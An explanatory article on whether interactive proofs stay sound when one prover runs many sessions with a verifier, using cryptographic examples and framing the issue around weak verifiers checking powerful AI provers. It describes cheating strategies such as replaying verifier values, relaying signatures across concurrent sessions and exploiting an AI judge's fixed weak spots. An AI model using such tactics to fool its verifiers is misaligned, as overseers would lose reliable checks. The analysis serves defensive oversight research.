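# Soundness when one prover runs many sessions with the same verifier

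## What does it mean for a proof to be sound in one session?

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim, called the statement, is true. The idea comes from complexity theory and cryptography, where the prover may have far more computing power than the verifier or hold a secret the verifier lacks, and the verifier has no reason to trust the prover. A session is one complete run of the conversation, about one statement, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects. A protocol (the fixed rules for who sends what, and when) is sound if a cheating prover almost never gets a false statement accepted.

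Cryptographers usually prove soundness for a single session run on its own. But a verifier often runs several sessions with the same prover, one after another or at the same time, and the prover may learn something in one session that helps it cheat in another. Whether soundness still holds depends on details such as what state the verifier keeps and who controls the order of the messages.

Later work starts from a definition in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989). The prover has unlimited computing power, but the verifier must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length. Both parties may toss coins. Completeness requires that when the statement is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier accepts with overwhelming probability. Soundness requires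 that when the statement is false, the verifier accepts with only negligible probability, whatever the prover does. A probability is negligible if, for every fixed k, it is below 1/nᵏ once the statement's length n is large enough.

A protocol's soundness error is the highest probability with which a cheating prover can get a false statement accepted. Many authors allow a single run to have a large soundness error, such as 1/2, because repetition can reduce it. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the verifier need not know anything about the prover's program, as long as it can trust the randomness of its own coins. Many soundness failures across multiple sessions arise through those coins.

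### The running example: two graphs that differ

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one turns it into the other. Anyone who knows the relabelling can easily prove that two graphs are isomorphic by giving it to the verifier to check. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder. When Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson took up the problem in the mid-1980s, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, nobody knew how to write a short proof for every non-isomorphic pair, and they instead gave a proof in the form of a short conversation between the prover and the verifier.

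Call the graphs G₀ and G₁. The statement is that they are not isomorphic. One round goes like this:

1. The verifier tosses a coin σ, which is 0 or 1, and keeps it secret. It takes the graph G_σ, shuffles the vertex labels at random, and sends the result, H.
2. The prover replies with a bit β, its answer to the question of which graph H came from.
3. The verifier checks whether β = σ.

Suppose first that the statement is true. Let G₀ be the path 1–2–3–4 and let G₁ be a star, with vertex 1 joined to the other three. Both have three edges, but a shuffled path is still a path and a shuffled star is still a star, so the prover answers correctly every time. The verifier could tell these two graphs apart unaided, but for graphs with thousands of vertices it may need the prover's extra power.

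Now suppose the statement is false, because G₁ is really the path 2–4–1–3. There are exactly 12 differently labelled paths on four vertices, and the shuffle yields each of them with probability 1/12, whichever of the two graphs the verifier started from. H therefore carries no trace of σ. The same holds for every isomorphic pair. For any graph K that can come out of the shuffle, as many relabellings turn G₀ into K as turn G₁ into K, so

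Pr[H = K | σ = 0] = Pr[H = K | σ = 1],

and since the coin is fair, Pr[σ = 1 | H] = 1/2. A prover with unlimited computing power is no better off than any other, because there is nothing to compute. It passes the round with probability 1/2.

The verifier repeats the round 40 times with fresh coins and accepts only if all 40 answers are right. This does not lower an honest prover's chance of being accepted, but a cheating prover passes with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in 1.1 trillion. Goldreich and colleagues have the verifier send all its shuffled graphs in one message and receive all the answers in another. The bound is the same, because each secret coin is independent of everything the prover sees. In both versions, the 40 rounds form one session, at the end of which the verifier makes one decision about one statement.

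### Proofs and arguments, coins, and the accept bit

The graph protocol is a proof because its bound holds against provers with unlimited computing power. An argument is sound only against provers with bounded computing power, usually those that run in polynomial time. A prover with enough computing power could cheat in an argument, but this is infeasible in practice if some mathematical problem is as hard as people believe. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) construct protocols of both kinds in *How to Avoid Debate*, using the other common terms, statistical soundness for proofs and computational soundness for arguments.

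The soundness of an argument depends on an assumption. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) doubt that relying on one is wise when the prover is a powerful AI system. They point to recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how much time certain search problems require. Related work assumes those results are correct and attacks the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty much deployed cryptography relies on. The claims may not hold up. If they do, some arguments will lose their soundness, but proofs that rest on no assumption will be unaffected.

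If the verifier tossed no coins, the prover could predict every question, and interactive proofs would cover only statements that already have short written proofs. In the graph protocol the coins are private, because if the verifier revealed σ, the prover could repeat it back.

In a public-coin protocol, the verifier just sends its coins to the prover. Goldreich and colleagues give an example for the opposite statement, that G₀ and G₁ *are* isomorphic. The prover sends a freshly shuffled copy H of G₁. The verifier tosses a coin and sends it, and the prover must then produce the relabelling between H and whichever graph the coin picked. If G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic, H can match at most one of them, so the prover fails with probability at least 1/2. Letting the prover see the coin does no harm here, because it has already sent H. Goldwasser and Sipser showed that any statement provable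 with private coins is also provable with public ones, though by a different protocol. The choice between them therefore doesn't affect which statements can be proved, but it matters a good deal when there are many sessions.

The accept bit is the verifier's final decision, when the prover gets to see it. In a single session, it arrives too late to help a cheating prover. If another session follows, the bit is one more message from the verifier to the prover, and one there was no reason to examine when analyzing a single session.

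### Cryptographic tools in plain words

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The sender locks in a value by sending a message that hides it from the receiver, and can later open the message to that value and no other. Encryption also hides a value, but whoever holds the decryption key can read it without the sender's help. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt using a key that the owner has published, but only the owner can decrypt. Some schemes are malleable, which means an outsider can tamper with a hidden value without learning it, for example by turning an encryption of an unknown number into an encryption of twice that number.

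With a digital signature, the signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to attach a short string to a message, and anyone can check that string against the public key. Without the secret key, nobody can sign a new message, even after collecting signatures on many other messages they chose.

A pseudorandom function turns a short secret seed and an input into an output that looks random. The same seed and input always give the same output. Someone without the seed cannot tell the output for a new input from fresh coin tosses, even after seeing the outputs for many inputs of their choice. A party can therefore replace a long table of random values with one short seed, but the values look random only as long as the seed stays secret.

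A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from a session except that the statement is true. A proof of this uses a simulator, an algorithm that lacks the prover's secret but still produces conversations that no efficient test can tell from real ones. Since the verifier could have produced such conversations alone, it learns nothing from taking part. For the public-coin protocol above, the simulator guesses the verifier's coin in advance and builds H from the graph it guessed. If the guess is wrong, it discards the attempt and runs the verifier again with a new H, so each round takes two tries on average. The simulator must also work for verifiers that break the rules, and the private-coin protocol fails this requirement. A dishonest verifier can send its own graph in place of H and learn from the answer which of the two graphs it matches. Goldwasser and colleagues noticed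 the same leak in one of their protocols about squares in modular arithmetic, where the verifier could send 42 and learn whether it was a square.

Knowledge soundness is a stronger requirement than soundness. A witness is the secret that makes a statement true, such as the relabelling between two isomorphic graphs. A protocol has knowledge soundness if there is an extractor, an algorithm that recovers a witness from any prover that succeeds often enough. This implies ordinary soundness, because a false statement has no witness to recover. For the public-coin protocol, the extractor lets the prover send H, asks for the relabelling from G₀, returns the prover to the moment just after it sent H, and asks for the relabelling from G₁. Together the two answers give the relabelling between G₀ and G₁. Returning the prover to an earlier state is called rewinding, and an extractor that doesn't need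 it is called "straight-line". In *Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers* (Birrell and Vadhan, 2009), the extractor's expected number of steps is at most a polynomial divided by p − s, where p is the prover's success probability and s is the soundness error. Extraction can therefore take very long when p is barely above s.

### Three ways to schedule sessions

Each sequential session starts after the previous one finishes. Parallel sessions run in lockstep, so every session's first message goes out before any session's second. Concurrent sessions may interleave in any order the prover chooses. According to Birrell and Vadhan, researchers first studied repeated runs to lower the soundness error, and only later because an adversary on a network might open several sessions at once.

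Here are two sessions of the graph protocol, cut down to one round each, in an order that only a concurrent schedule allows:

| Time | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifier sends shuffled graph | |
| 2 | | Verifier sends shuffled graph |
| 3 | | Prover answers |
| 4 | | Verifier decides; prover sees the accept bit |
| 5 | Prover answers | |
| 6 | Verifier decides | |

Session B starts and ends while session A is waiting for a reply. By time 5 the prover has seen all of B, including the result, and can use it to choose its answer in A. This doesn't help the prover in this protocol, because the coin in A is independent of everything in B, but it can help in other protocols.

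Micali and Reyzin, in *Soundness in the Public-Key Model*, define these schedules precisely as attacks. Their sequential prover picks each new statement after seeing how the earlier sessions went, and their concurrent prover can open a new session at any time. They also observe that one-session soundness suffices in the classical setting, where the verifier keeps no secrets. Dwork, Naor and Sahai, in *Concurrent Zero-Knowledge*, point out that zero-knowledge protocols running concurrently remain proofs but may stop being zero-knowledge.

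### What a one-session theorem covers

A soundness theorem for one session has this form: for every false statement x and every prover strategy P\*, the verifier V accepts x with probability at most s(n), where n is the length of x and the probability is over the coins tossed in that session.

The order of those phrases matters, because the statement is fixed first, the prover then gets the best strategy for that statement, and the verifier tosses its coins last. The bound therefore assumes fresh coins and does not cover a verifier that reuses them. It also assumes a single verifier that follows its program exactly and whose only input, besides its coins, is the statement. A verifier that carries a secret key from one session to the next needs a different theorem. The bound also assumes that P\* talks only to V. For arguments, Goldreich and colleagues let the cheating prover hold extra information,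 but it must be fixed before the protocol starts, which excludes advice that arrives partway through from another running session.

This question arises for AI systems because a weak verifier may soon have to check much stronger provers. Chen and colleagues, and later Guan and colleagues, treat a powerful model as the prover and a person as the verifier. Guan and colleagues also consider a smaller model as the verifier, and they let the verifier rewind the prover. Because a model is software, whoever runs it can start many instances, each holding sessions with the same verifier, in any order and perhaps all at once. The verifier may also not behave as the theorem assumes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for a human who sometimes carries out a check wrongly, but their soundness bound requires someone to supply an upper limit on how often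 each check passes a false claim. When the verifier is a neural network, researchers rely more on experiments. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train a limited verifier alongside stronger, untrusted provers and test the method on a toy version of the graph problem. *Trust but Verify* (2026) pairs two language models and makes no claim of formal soundness, because a model near the limit of its ability may miss a flawed argument.

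## When does soundness in one session carry over to many?

If the verifier keeps no secrets and tosses fresh coins in each session, a protocol that is sound in one session stays sound in many, even if the prover chooses the order in which they open. If each session has soundness error e, the chance of at least one false acceptance in s sessions is at most s × e.

Micali and Reyzin point out that soundness in one session carries over to many in what they call the classical model, where the verifier runs in polynomial time and the prover knows everything the verifier knows except its coins. The prover can imitate such a verifier, so if it can cheat in one of many sessions, it can also cheat in a single session by simulating the others itself. This result is easy to miss because work on the subject concentrates on settings where it fails.

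### Turning many sessions into one

Let P\* be a prover that opens up to s sessions with the verifier V and sometimes gets a false statement accepted. We can build from it a lone prover, L, that has only one session with V:

1. L picks a number i between 1 and s at random. This is its guess at the session in which P\* will cheat successfully.
2. L runs P\* as a subroutine. When P\* opens any session other than number i, L plays the verifier: it tosses its own coins, follows V's rules, and tells P\* the accept bit at the end.
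3. When P\* opens session i, L opens its one real session with V about the same statement, and passes the messages back and forth.
4. When V decides, L stops.

L's imitation verifiers run the same program as V, with coins from the same distribution. P\*'s view is therefore distributed exactly as it would be with s real verifiers, and P\* cheats with the same probability.

Take the two interleaved sessions of the graph protocol, A and B, where session B starts and ends while A is waiting for a reply. Suppose L guesses A. V sends its shuffled graph for A, and L passes it to P\*. When P\* opens session B, L plays the verifier without V's help. It tosses its own coin, shuffles the matching graph, reads P\*'s answer and tells P\* whether it was right. P\* then answers in A, and L forwards the answer to V. If B could raise P\*'s chance of answering correctly in A above 1/2, L could beat 1/2 in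 a single session, which we know is impossible.

The one-session bound fixes the statement before the prover picks its strategy, but it still applies when P\* chooses its statement for session i after watching other sessions. This is because V's coins for session i are independent of everything that happened before the session opened. If a fixed history up to that moment leads P\* to a false statement x, then continuing from that history is one strategy for proving x, so it succeeds with probability at most e. Averaging over all histories gives the same bound. In an argument, the fixed history counts as the extra information that a cheating prover may hold from the start.

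Now write pᵢ for the probability that session i ends with V accepting a false statement. L guesses each session with probability 1/s, so it succeeds with probability (p₁ + … + pₛ)/s. L is an ordinary one-session prover, so this is at most e, and therefore

p₁ + … + pₛ ≤ s × e.

The sum on the left is the expected number of false acceptances. By the union bound, the probability of at least one false acceptance is at most this expected number, which is at most s × e. The factor s appears because L has to guess in advance which session will end in a false acceptance.

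The bound also holds when P\* consists of many machines. For example, a thousand instances of an AI model that share everything they learn count as a single strategy that opens s sessions.

L also does more work than P\*, because it runs up to s − 1 imitation verifiers. For a proof this doesn't matter, since the bound holds against unlimited computing power. For an argument, e has to be the soundness error against provers with enough time to run P\* and all those verifiers. The extra work is usually modest. In Chen and colleagues' argument system, the verifier's running time grows roughly in proportion to n + 1/ε, where n is the input length and 1/ε is, up to a constant, the number of places at which the verifier asks the prover to open a commitment. But the computation being checked also queries an outside source of answers, so L would presumably need access to that source to imitate the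 verifier faithfully.

### What the factor s costs

A prover that makes a separate attempt in each of s sessions succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − e)ˢ, which is very close to s × e when s × e is small. The factor of s therefore reflects a real increase in the prover's chance of success.

The graph protocol with 40 rounds has e = 2⁻⁴⁰. Over a billion sessions, s × e is about 0.0009, so the chance that the verifier accepts any false statement is at most about one in 1,100. To keep the total at 2⁻⁴⁰, the verifier needs 70 rounds per session, because a billion is slightly less than 2³⁰. Each time the number of sessions doubles, the verifier needs one more round per session to keep the same bound.

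With e = 1/3 and a thousand sessions, s × e is about 333, which is useless as a bound on the probability of at least one false acceptance because every probability is at most 1. A prover that cheats in each session separately can expect about 333 false acceptances, and its chance of getting none is (2/3)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁶. To reduce the error, the verifier must repeat the protocol for each statement. Running it 32 times in a row and accepting only if every run succeeds would bring the bound for a thousand statements below 2⁻⁴⁰.

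Designers sometimes leave such factors out. *Another look at tightness* (Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar, 2012) studies message authentication codes, which are short tags that let people who share a secret key check that nobody has altered a message. The natural security proof for many users works by guessing which user the attacker will target, much as L guesses a session, and loses a factor equal to the number of users. Chatterjee and colleagues found that if designers choose parameters without making up for that loss, the scheme's guaranteed security with many users is lower than it should be.

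The verifier can also limit s by running sessions one after another and refusing to deal with a prover again after one rejection. With e = 1/3, the prover's expected number of false acceptances is then at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, however many sessions it had planned. The rule doesn't affect an honest prover if the protocol never rejects a true statement. It only works if the verifier can recognise a prover that comes back under another name, and it does little against concurrent sessions, because the prover can open them all before the first rejection.

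Sometimes the verifier cannot count the prover's attempts. Many deployed systems replace the verifier's coins with the output of a hash function, a fixed public function whose outputs look random. The prover computes the coins by hashing its own messages, and no verifier takes part until someone checks the finished proof. *Fiat-Shamir Security of FRI and Related SNARKs* (Block, Garreta and colleagues, 2023) analyses this method for FRI, a protocol for checking that a long table of values is close to a polynomial of low degree. Blockchain projects use FRI to help secure hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of these projects have 80 or 96 bits of interactive security, meaning that the best known attack on the live version succeeds with probability 2⁻⁸⁰ or 2⁻⁹⁶.

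If each live session has a soundness error of 2⁻⁸⁰, the errors over a billion sessions would add up to about 2⁻⁵⁰. When a hash function supplies the coins instead, the prover can privately try messages until it gets coins that suit it. Block and colleagues bound the prover's success probability by the error of a single round times the number of hashes the prover computes, plus a small term for the hash function itself. If the error per round is 2⁻⁸⁰, a prover that computes 2⁶⁰ hashes could succeed with probability as high as about 2⁻²⁰, and the verifier sees only the attempt that worked.

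### What coordination can change

Expected values add up even when events depend on each other, so the prover can make its successes cluster but cannot raise their expected number above s × e.

Suppose again that e = 1/3 and there are a thousand sessions, but that a prover could link them so that V accepts all thousand false statements with probability 1/3 and none with probability 2/3. The expected number of false acceptances is still about 333, the same as for a prover that cheats in each session separately. But the chance of at least one false acceptance falls from near certainty to 1/3, while the chance of a thousand rises from practically zero to 1/3. Linking is better for the verifier if a single false acceptance does all the damage, and worse if the damage comes from many false acceptances together, as it might when several safeguards depend on the same protocol.

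How close a prover can come to the all-or-nothing pattern depends on the schedule. In sequential sessions, V's coins in each new session are independent of everything before, so the chance of a thousand false acceptances in a row is at most (1/3)¹⁰⁰⁰. In parallel sessions of some arguments, a prover can come close to the all-or-nothing pattern.

In every schedule, the bound of s × e on the expected number of false acceptances still limits the chance that many occur together. The chance of m or more false acceptances is at most s × e/m, since otherwise the expected number would exceed s × e. So the chance that all s sessions end in false acceptance is at most e. For a billion sessions with e = 2⁻⁴⁰, the chance that at least half do is at most 2⁻³⁹.

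### The premises

The argument rests on six premises. Each has a counterexample that shows what can happen without it.

1. *The verifier keeps no secret from one session to the next.* In one of Micali and Reyzin's constructions, the verifier computes a value from the statement with a pseudorandom function whose seed it keeps secret, accepts at once if the prover's opening message equals that value, and otherwise reveals the value, so a prover that fails on a false statement succeeds the next time it tries the same one.
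2. *The verifier tosses fresh coins in every session.* In another of their constructions, the verifier picks a long random string, accepts any prover that guesses it and otherwise reveals it, so a prover that can restart the verifier with the same coins needs only two attempts.
3. *The prover can imitate the verifier efficiently.* Suppose a very powerful verifier begins each session by factoring one number of the prover's choice, then picks a large number of its own and accepts if the prover can factor it: a prover with two sessions open can take the number from one and have the verifier factor it in the other.
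4. *The verifier judges each session separately.* A verifier that accepts a statement only if a hundred parallel sessions all succeed might expect an error of e¹⁰⁰, but there are arguments in which a cheating prover passes all hundred about as often as it passes one.
5. *The claim is about a fact and not about who is speaking.* If the claim is "I know the secret key", an impostor can forward the verifier's questions to the real owner of the key in another session and send back the owner's answers.
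6. *Errors come from the verifier's coins and not from fixed flaws.* A verifier that always falls for one particular wrong argument will accept it in all thousand sessions, even if it makes only one mistake per thousand on ordinary cases.

L needs the first three premises to imitate the other verifiers. If V has a secret seed, L cannot compute the value that an imitated verifier should reveal. If P\* restarts session i, L would have to restart the real V, which a one-session prover cannot do. The random-string construction involves no lasting secret and no unproved assumption, so even a verifier with no lasting secret needs fresh coins. *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) studies protocols that stay sound even when the prover can force the verifier to reuse its coins.

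The argument can still work when the verifier has a lasting secret, because L needs the verifier's answers, not the secret. Micali and Reyzin prove a protocol of this sort sound when the prover gets only one try at each statement. The verifier's only message is the output of a keyed function on the statement, with a proof that the output is correct. In the security proof, an algorithm that must distinguish one output of the function from a random string guesses which session the prover will cheat in. It may request the function's output on any other statement, so it can play the verifier in the earlier sessions. If the prover could use the same statement twice, the algorithm would need to request the output it has to distinguish. The protocol actually fails in that case, because a prover that has seen the verifier's message once can use it to get a false statement accepted on the second try.

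Efficient imitation matters only for arguments, since a prover with unlimited computing power can imitate any verifier whose program it knows. In the factoring example, a single session is safe because the verifier picks its number after it has finished helping the prover. The attack works only if sessions overlap. If they run one after another, the prover has no useful number to send, because the verifier hasn't yet picked its number for the next session.

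The impostor who forwards questions does not break soundness. Soundness concerns only false statements, and a statement such as "this public key has a matching secret key" is true because somebody holds the secret key. *Concurrent Knowledge-Extraction in the Public-Key Model* (2009) makes the same point about protocols in which the verifier also proves things to the prover. A malicious prover may be able to use the verifier's proofs in other sessions to get a true statement accepted without having a witness for it. L cannot imitate the owner of the key either, because L does not know the secret key.

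A fixed flaw in the judge affects e itself, because e is the best possible cheating prover's chance of success. Counting how often an AI judge accepts wrong answers in a sample of ordinary cases doesn't measure e, because nobody in the sample was searching for the judge's weak spots. If the judge accepts some false statement every time it comes with a certain argument, then e = 1 and the bound s × e is just s. Repetition doesn't help, because the judge will make the same mistake on every run.

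## What goes wrong when the verifier keeps a secret between sessions?

A verifier that uses the same secret in every session may leak a little of it with each reply. A prover that collects enough of these leaks can get a false statement accepted, even if the protocol is sound in one session. The bound of s × e on false acceptances in s sessions doesn't rule this out, because its proof has a prover in one session imitate the verifier in all the others, which it may be unable to do without the secret.

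Cryptographers ran into this problem in two settings. In zero-knowledge protocols where the verifier publishes a key, the verifier's messages leak the secret. In outsourced computation, where a client checks a server's answers with a stored secret, the accept bit alone can leak it.

### The bare public-key model

Canetti, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proposed the bare public-key model in 2000. Before any session starts, each verifier generates a secret key and a matching public key, and puts the public key in a file that every prover can read. The verifier uses the same secret key in all its sessions. As Micali and Reyzin explain, the model requires less than the public-key infrastructure behind ordinary digital signatures, where somebody must vouch that a key belongs to its owner. Here nobody checks the keys, and each verifier only has to settle on a limited number of them in advance.

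The verifier's key reduces the number of messages needed to protect the prover. Canetti and colleagues wanted resettable zero-knowledge, a strong form of zero-knowledge in which the prover's secret stays safe even if the verifier can rewind the prover and make it reuse its random coins, as could happen if the prover is a smart card in hostile hands. A fixed number of messages is enough with public keys, but without them the number has to grow with the length of the statement, at least when the simulator treats the verifier as a black box. Such a simulator sends messages to the verifier's program and reads the replies but doesn't use its code.

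In the protocol by Canetti and colleagues, the verifier first proves that it knows its secret key. Anyone who knows this key can make the verifier accept any statement. The simulator rewinds the verifier, extracts the key from this proof, and uses the key in place of the witness. A real prover cannot rewind the verifier, so it shouldn't be able to get the key.

Keeping a secret key between sessions helps the simulator but makes soundness fragile. Every protocol that Micali and Reyzin knew of in this model was an argument, because a prover with enough computing power could work out the secret key from the public one. To cheat, a prover with limited computing power has to get the key, or something equally useful, from the verifier's replies.

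### Four kinds of soundness

Soundness now depends on how the prover may schedule its sessions, so Micali and Reyzin define four kinds. In each, the verifier generates its keys first, and the prover sees the public key before it chooses any statement. The prover can hold up to s(n) sessions, where n is the length of the statements and s is any polynomial. The protocol is sound if the chance that the verifier ever accepts a false statement is negligible.

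| Kind of soundness | What the cheating prover may do |
|---|---|
| One-time | Run sessions one after another, with a new statement each time |
| Sequential | Run sessions one after another, and try the same statement again |
| Concurrent | Interleave sessions in any order, with fresh verifier coins in each |
| Resettable | Interleave sessions, and restart the verifier with the same coins |

Each kind implies the ones above it. If the verifier has no secrets, the first three are equivalent.

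One-time soundness is useful if the verifier can stop a prover from trying the same statement twice, for example by remembering every statement on which a prover has failed. If several machines share the key, they must also share this list. The restriction applies only to the exact string, so a prover can relabel the vertices of a graph and try the same claim again. A one-time sound protocol must remain sound against such attempts.

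### Replaying a value from an earlier session

Micali and Reyzin show that the four kinds of soundness differ by weakening a protocol that has one of them. They add a few opening messages unrelated to the statement being proved, after which the verifier either accepts at once or continues with the original protocol. An honest prover sends zeros and ignores the replies, so the protocol stays complete and zero-knowledge.

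To separate one-time from sequential soundness, they add a random seed for a pseudorandom function to the verifier's secret key. Write F(x) for the function's n-bit output on the statement x. The protocol begins like this:

1. The prover sends an n-bit string β.
2. The verifier computes F(x). If β = F(x), it accepts x and stops.
3. Otherwise, it sends F(x) to the prover, and the two continue with the original protocol.

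A prover with a false statement x therefore needs only two sessions. It collects F(x) in the first and opens the second with it.

A prover that never repeats a statement gains nothing from the extra messages. For a new statement, F(x) still looks random, so a guess is correct with probability about 2⁻ⁿ. A lone prover can pick its own seed, simulate the extra messages, and forward the rest to a verifier of the original protocol. Therefore, if the weakened protocol weren't one-time sound, the original wouldn't be either.

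Even after a million sessions of this attack, the prover would be no closer to knowing the verifier's seed. But it only needs one value that the verifier computed from the seed.

### Getting a signature from a second session

To separate sequential from concurrent soundness, Micali and Reyzin give the verifier a key for digital signatures. The new opening has three messages:

1. The prover sends a string M.
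2. The verifier sends back its signature on M, along with a random n-bit string M′.
3. The prover sends another string. If it is a valid signature on M′, the verifier accepts at once. Otherwise, they continue with the original protocol.

A prover that can hold two sessions open at once cheats as follows:

| Time | Session A, about a false statement | Session B, about any statement |
|---|---|---|
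| 1 | Prover sends zeros | |
| 2 | Verifier sends a signature on the zeros, and M′ | |
| 3 | | Prover sends M′ |
| 4 | | Verifier sends a signature on M′, and a new random string |
| 5 | Prover sends the signature on M′ | |
| 6 | Verifier accepts | |

If sessions have to run one after another, the prover can still get M′ signed, but only after session A has ended. The verifier picks a new random string for each session, so earlier signatures don't help unless it happens to pick a string it has already signed. With n = 128 and a billion earlier signatures, the chance of that is about 2⁻⁹⁸. Otherwise, the prover would have to forge a signature.

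These two protocols are artificial, but natural ones can fail too. *Concurrent Knowledge Extraction in Public-Key Models* (Yao, Yung and Zhao, 2014) discusses a zero-knowledge protocol that Feige and Shamir did not design for this model. In the public-key version, the verifier's public key consists of two outputs of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. The verifier knows an input that gives one of these outputs. In each session, the verifier proves that it knows such an input, and the prover then proves that it knows either such an input or a witness for the statement.

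Yao and colleagues report that this version is not concurrently sound. The danger is that even if the statement is false, the prover's claim holds for anyone who knows an input, and the verifier is proving in other sessions that it knows one.

### Why the original security proof breaks

The protocol that Canetti and colleagues published with the model is sequentially sound, but Micali and Reyzin doubt that anyone can prove it concurrently sound using known methods.

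The problem lies in the opening, where the verifier proves that it knows its secret key. It runs k parallel copies of a three-message exchange in which the verifier sends a commitment, the prover replies with a one-bit challenge, and the verifier responds. A verifier that doesn't know the key can prepare for only one of the two possible challenges in each copy, so it passes all k copies with probability about 2⁻ᵏ.

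The soundness proof supposes that some prover P\* can cheat, and uses P\* to build an algorithm that solves a problem assumed to be hard. This algorithm must play the verifier without the secret key. The best known method is in effect to guess all k challenge bits in advance, prepare the commitments to fit, and rewind P\* when the guess is wrong, which takes about 2ᵏ attempts. Canetti and colleagues still reach a contradiction because they assume that the hard problem takes more than 2³ᵏ steps. This technique, called complexity leveraging, makes one part of a protocol so much harder to break than another that a security proof can break the weaker part by brute force and still contradict the assumed hardness of the stronger part.

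Now suppose that P\* opens L sessions in lockstep. P\* can wait for all the commitments before it sends any challenge, so the algorithm has to guess all Lk challenge bits together, which takes about 2ᴸᵏ steps. The problem is assumed to take 2¹²⁰ steps to solve. If k = 40, the algorithm takes 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion, for one session and reaches 2¹²⁰ with three. With four, it takes 2¹⁶⁰ steps, and an algorithm that slow can solve the problem without contradicting the assumption.

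This difficulty doesn't arise when sessions run sequentially. The algorithm gets past one session's challenges before the next session starts, so the work adds up instead of multiplying. A stronger hardness assumption doesn't remove the difficulty, since for any fixed hardness 2ᶜᵏ the prover can open more than c sessions.

Micali and Reyzin show that the known proof stops working with four sessions, but they don't show how to cheat. They leave open whether someone could find a much faster way to imitate the verifier or a new kind of proof.

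One way around the problem is to limit the use of each key. In *Min-Round Resettable Zero-Knowledge In The Public-Key Model* (Micali and Reyzin, 2001), the verifier decides in advance how many sessions it will hold with a key, counts them, and stops at that limit. This gives a concurrently sound protocol with only three messages. The work of generating the key grows in proportion to the limit, but the work in each session grows only with the limit's logarithm. The verifier must check and increase the counter in one indivisible step, so several machines using the same key would need a shared counter.

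*Constant-Round Resettable Zero Knowledge with Concurrent Soundness in the Bare Public-Key Model* (Di Crescenzo, Persiano and Visconti, 2004) avoids the counter with a puzzle. The prover picks a random input to a one-way function and sends the verifier the output. The verifier then proves that it knows either its secret key or the input, without revealing which. A real verifier uses its key. The algorithm in the soundness proof has no key, so it finds the input by trying every possibility, without rewinding P\*. If the input is m bits long, L sessions take about L × 2ᵐ steps, where the older method needs 2ᴸᵏ. The input has to be short enough for this search to fit within the running time that the hardness assumptions allow, but long enough that a dishonest verifier can't find it.

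### How many messages concurrent soundness needs

The puzzle protocol has four messages. Micali and Reyzin had already proved that no black-box zero-knowledge protocol in this model can be concurrently sound with fewer than four, except for problems that an efficient randomised algorithm can decide without a prover.

The proof adapts an argument by Goldreich and Krawczyk for protocols without keys. Suppose there were a three-message protocol. An efficient algorithm could then decide whether a statement x is true, without a prover, by running the protocol's simulator on x and playing the honest verifier against it. If x is true, the simulator produces an accepting conversation, because its output has to look like a real session. If x is false, it almost never does, because otherwise it could serve as a cheating prover.

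A cheating prover can't rewind the verifier as a simulator can. But in a three-message protocol the verifier sends only one message before deciding, so rewinding it to try a different opening message achieves about as much as opening another session. A concurrent prover can therefore do what the simulator does. Without keys, concurrent sessions help a cheating prover no more than a single session does, so the argument extends to a prover with one session. With keys this last step fails, so the lower bound covers only protocols that are sound against concurrent provers.

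Micali and Reyzin give a three-message protocol with one-time soundness. They left open whether three messages could also give sequential soundness. Alwen, Persiano and Visconti later showed, in *Impossibility and Feasibility Results for Zero Knowledge with Public Keys*, that three messages are not enough if the protocol must also be black-box zero-knowledge against concurrent verifiers.

Micali and Reyzin proposed a four-message protocol for sequential soundness in their Theorem 6, but they have since retracted the theorem, and a note at the front of the paper says it is "not known to be true". Ten years after publication, Scafuro and Visconti (2012), in *On Round-Optimal Zero Knowledge in the Bare Public-Key Model*, had found subtle difficulties in the simulation meant to prove zero-knowledge. They also gave a new four-message protocol that is resettably zero-knowledge and concurrently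 sound, so four messages are enough. Their criticism extends to the simulations in other earlier work on the model, which probably casts doubt on the zero-knowledge claim of the 2004 puzzle protocol too, though that protocol's soundness is proved separately.

Black-box zero-knowledge protocols cannot have resettable soundness here, however many messages they use, again except for problems the verifier can solve without a prover. Yung and Zhao (2005) note in *Concurrently Knowledge-Extractable Resettable-ZK in the Bare Public-Key Model* that many had therefore considered concurrent soundness the best achievable.

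### Checking outsourced computation

In delegated computation, a client with little computing power asks a powerful worker to compute F(x), and wants to check the answer without redoing the work. The statement is that F(x) = y. Chung, Kalai and Vadhan (2010), in *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, build such a scheme in steps, starting from earlier work by Gennaro, Gentry and Parno:

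1. Before it has a job to send, the client picks a random input r and computes F(r) itself. Later, it sends the worker x and r in random order, and checks the result for r. If x also looks random, a worker that falsifies one of the two results is caught half the time.
2. Usually x does not look random, so the client encrypts it with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets the worker compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The test input is now an encryption of zeros, which the worker cannot tell from an encryption of x.
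3. The client sends many encryptions of x and many test inputs. To cheat, the worker has to give wrong results for all the copies of x and right results for all the tests, and its chance of doing so shrinks exponentially with the number of copies.
4. The worker could cheat easily if it learned the test inputs, so at this point the client can use them only once. To reuse them, it encrypts the whole message again under another key, and the worker does all its computing inside this second layer.

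The client's preparation takes at least about as much work as computing F, so it saves work only over many jobs. But after step 4, the scheme is sound only until the worker learns that the client has rejected an answer.

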